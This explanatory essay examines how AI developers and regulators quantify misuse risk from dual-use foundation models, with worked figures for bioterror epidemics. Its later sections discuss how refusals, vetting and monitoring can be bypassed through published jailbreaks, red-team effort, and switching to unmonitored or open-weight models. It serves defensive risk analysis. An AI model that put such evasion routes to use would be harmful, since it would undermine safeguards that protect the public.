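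In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). NIST asks developers to identify who might misuse a model and how, estimate the likely harm, and test the model before release in ways that reflect what a real attacker could do. The second draft emphasizes marginal, or counterfactual, risk more than the first did. NIST also asks developers to keep looking for misuse after release, when evidence about intent starts to appear.

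Neither document settles how much risk is too much. The British government doesn't set a limit for its National Risk Register either, but it has a consistent way of comparing rare, severe events with common, milder ones. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each risk, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. They then plot it on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact.

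Righetti's baseline of 0.15% a year is about 0.3% over the two-year period the register uses for malicious risks, which would fall in the second-lowest likelihood band (0.2–1%). His first AI scenario gives about 2.1%, one band higher. His figures are for the whole world, so this comparison only illustrates the scale. Both cases would fall in the highest impact band. In the 2023 edition, that band starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an epidemic that kills 10,000 people gets the same impact rating as one that kills 10 million.

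The grid is better for comparing risks by eye than for calculation. Suppose one event has a 0.3% chance of killing 10,000 people and another has a 10% chance of killing 50. The first is in likelihood band two and impact band five, and the second is in likelihood band four and impact band three. Multiplying the band numbers, a common shortcut, gives the second event the higher score, 12 against 10, even though its expected toll is five deaths and the first event's is 30.

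### Compared with which other models?

A company can measure the risk a new model adds against a world without such AI, or against the models people can already use. The three companies' frameworks include both comparisons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the first to decide whether a capability is dangerous, as the table shows. All three companies then take existing models into account when they decide how to respond.

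The second comparison seems reasonable for a single company. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, withholding a new one inconveniences legitimate users and stops few attackers. Google DeepMind accordingly lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors that decide whether a release is acceptable.

Companies with equally capable models can each argue that withdrawing their own would not reduce risk, even when safeguards on all the models would. Suppose three companies sell such models without safeguards, and the yearly risk of a lone-actor epidemic is 1.1% if any of the models is available and 0.16% if none is. If one company withdrew its model, the risk would stay at 1.1%. If all three added effective safeguards, most of the 0.94-percentage-point increase would disappear.

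Small increases in risk can accumulate when each release is compared only with existing models. If a rule forbids any release that raises the risk by more than 10% over those models, ten successive releases that each raise it by exactly 10% will all pass, though together they multiply the risk by about 2.6. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the risk in 2021 or in a world without generative AI, would reveal the total increase.

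Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

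The argument is sound if rivals would carry on, but it gives each company an incentive to believe that they would. Anthropic has added some checks. It promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. When a comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the report. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

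Models that anyone can download make the dispute more pressing, because nobody can withdraw them and users can remove their safeguards. Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If the lag in the ability to help an attacker were the same as the lag on general benchmarks, safeguards on a closed model would delay misuse of each new capability by only about three months.

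The delay could still be valuable. If the capability adds 0.94 percentage points to the yearly risk, as in the example of the three companies, a three-month delay would avoid about 0.24 points, or nearly 6,000 expected deaths at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Defenders could also use the time to fix software or improve checks on orders of synthetic DNA. But Raschka calculated the gap from general benchmark scores, and the gap in practical laboratory help could be longer or shorter.

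The size of closed models' lead in capability does not justify releasing a downloadable model. A closed model that refuses dangerous requests gives an attacker less help than its test scores suggest, so a downloadable model should be compared with the help people can actually get from closed ones. The first downloadable model to reach a dangerous level of capability may add a great deal of risk, even if it arrives three months after an equally capable closed one.

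A government can require every company to act at the same time. To limit the total risk, it therefore needs a fixed baseline to compare against, such as the tools available in 2021, regardless of what is already on the market.

### Safeguards as numbers in the risk chain

The frameworks describe safeguards in words, but most of these safeguards correspond to a factor in the risk chain. Vetted access reduces the number of people who have the capability. Refusals and classifiers reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds, and monitoring increases the chance that somebody stops the attacker. Anthropic's 2024 plans combined all of these in four layers: access controls, classifiers that filter conversations as they happen, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid response to new jailbreaks.

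The science graduates in Righetti's first AI scenario can illustrate the effect of each safeguard. The safeguard strengths below are invented, and the rest of his model is unchanged.

| Situation | Would-be attackers who make the virus without the AI company stopping them | Yearly risk from science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 1% | 0.03% |
| AI without safeguards | 11% | 0.34% |
| Vetting gives access to one graduate in ten | 2% | 0.06% |
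| Refusals deny useful help to 80% of would-be attackers | 3% | 0.09% |
| The same refusals, and monitoring stops 30% of those who get past them | 2.3% | 0.07% |

The refusals remove 80% of the added risk only if the people they stop are typical of those who try. Suppose 100 people try, and AI raises the success rate of ten skilled people from 20% to 50% and that of the other 90 from 1% to 5%. This adds 6.6 expected successes. Refusals that stop 90 people at random would remove 90% of this increase on average. But if the ten who get through are the skilled ones, three of the extra successes remain, so the refusals remove only 55%.

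People who are refused can also use another model. If those 80% download one that raises their success rate to 6%, the overall rate in the table becomes 7% instead of 3%, and the refusals remove only 40% of the added risk. A company that counts blocked requests would see no difference between the two cases.

Vetting has a different weakness because it favours people with expertise. Companies want to give scientists access to more capable models, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme for trusted developers who work on defences against epidemics. Someone like Bruce Ivins would probably have qualified. In Righetti's scenario, AI's effect on laboratory success adds about 0.53 percentage points to the yearly risk, of which biology PhDs account for 0.12. Vetting that admitted all biology PhDs and nobody else would remove about three quarters of that increase but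 leave the part caused by the people most able to carry out an attack.

Monitoring can reduce more than the risk that AI adds, because it may catch people who would have succeeded without AI. Suppose every would-be attacker consults the chatbot, refusals deny help to 98% of them, and monitoring stops 30% of the whole group. The overall success rate would be about 0.84%, below the 1% without AI. This case is optimistic, because a detector would flag many innocent users and attackers can easily switch to an unmonitored service.

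Google DeepMind also considers how often people have tried to misuse models at a given level, and requires stronger safeguards if attempts are common. This makes the intent rate an explicit part of the decision. The approach works well for cybercrime, where attempts are frequent enough to count, but much less well for epidemics.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers have long used such arguments for nuclear plants and other dangerous installations. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument", which serves the same purpose.

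*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical developer. The developer first hires a red team to get harmful help from the protected model and measures how much effort this takes. It then puts the result into an uplift model, which estimates how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter and how much risk would remain. If the remaining risk is below a limit set in advance, the developer can argue that release is acceptable. After release, it keeps updating the estimate as people discover new ways around the safeguards, so that it can respond before the risk passes the limit.

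Measuring how much effort a red team needs to defeat a safeguard has an advantage over measuring only whether it succeeds, because skilled testers nearly always get through eventually, as GAO's investigators did with all four chatbots they tested. If only success were recorded, a safeguard that takes them a few minutes to defeat would get the same result as one that takes them a month, although the second would deter far more people.

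Righetti's persistence curve gives a rough idea of how many attackers would give up if safeguards slowed them down. On this curve, half of the remaining attackers give up each time the time spent doubles. If an attack takes three months with AI and getting round the safeguards adds another three, the share of attackers who last long enough falls by half. If the attack already takes a year, the same delay reduces the share by only a fifth. Safeguards that add a delay therefore deter the most people when AI has made the rest of the attack quick.

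The weakest assumption is that each attacker has to do the work alone. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the effort for everyone else may fall from months to minutes. The red team's estimate is then wrong for all attackers at once, and the safety case depends on how quickly the developer notices and fixes the problem. This is why Clymer and colleagues treat monitoring after release as part of the argument. The safety case for a downloadable model cannot rest on such monitoring, because the developer cannot fix copies that people already have.

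A developer can measure the red team's effort fairly well, but it has to assume how many people would attack and how long they would persist. It should therefore repeat the calculation with different values for these two assumptions and report which values would put the risk above the limit.

The company that wants to release a model usually also judges the argument for releasing it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version of that framework, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance OpenAI would accept for its misuse safeguards. Anthropic requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain cases, such as when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information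 readers need to judge the risk.

Outside review of a safety case matters because the chance that its argument is wrong can be larger than the calculated risk. Suppose a developer calculates that a release would add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic, but there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw and the true increase is 0.3 points. The expected increase is then 0.039 points, almost four times the calculated increase. Halving the calculated risk with better safeguards would lower the expected increase only to about 0.035 points, while halving the chance of a serious flaw would lower it to about 0.025.
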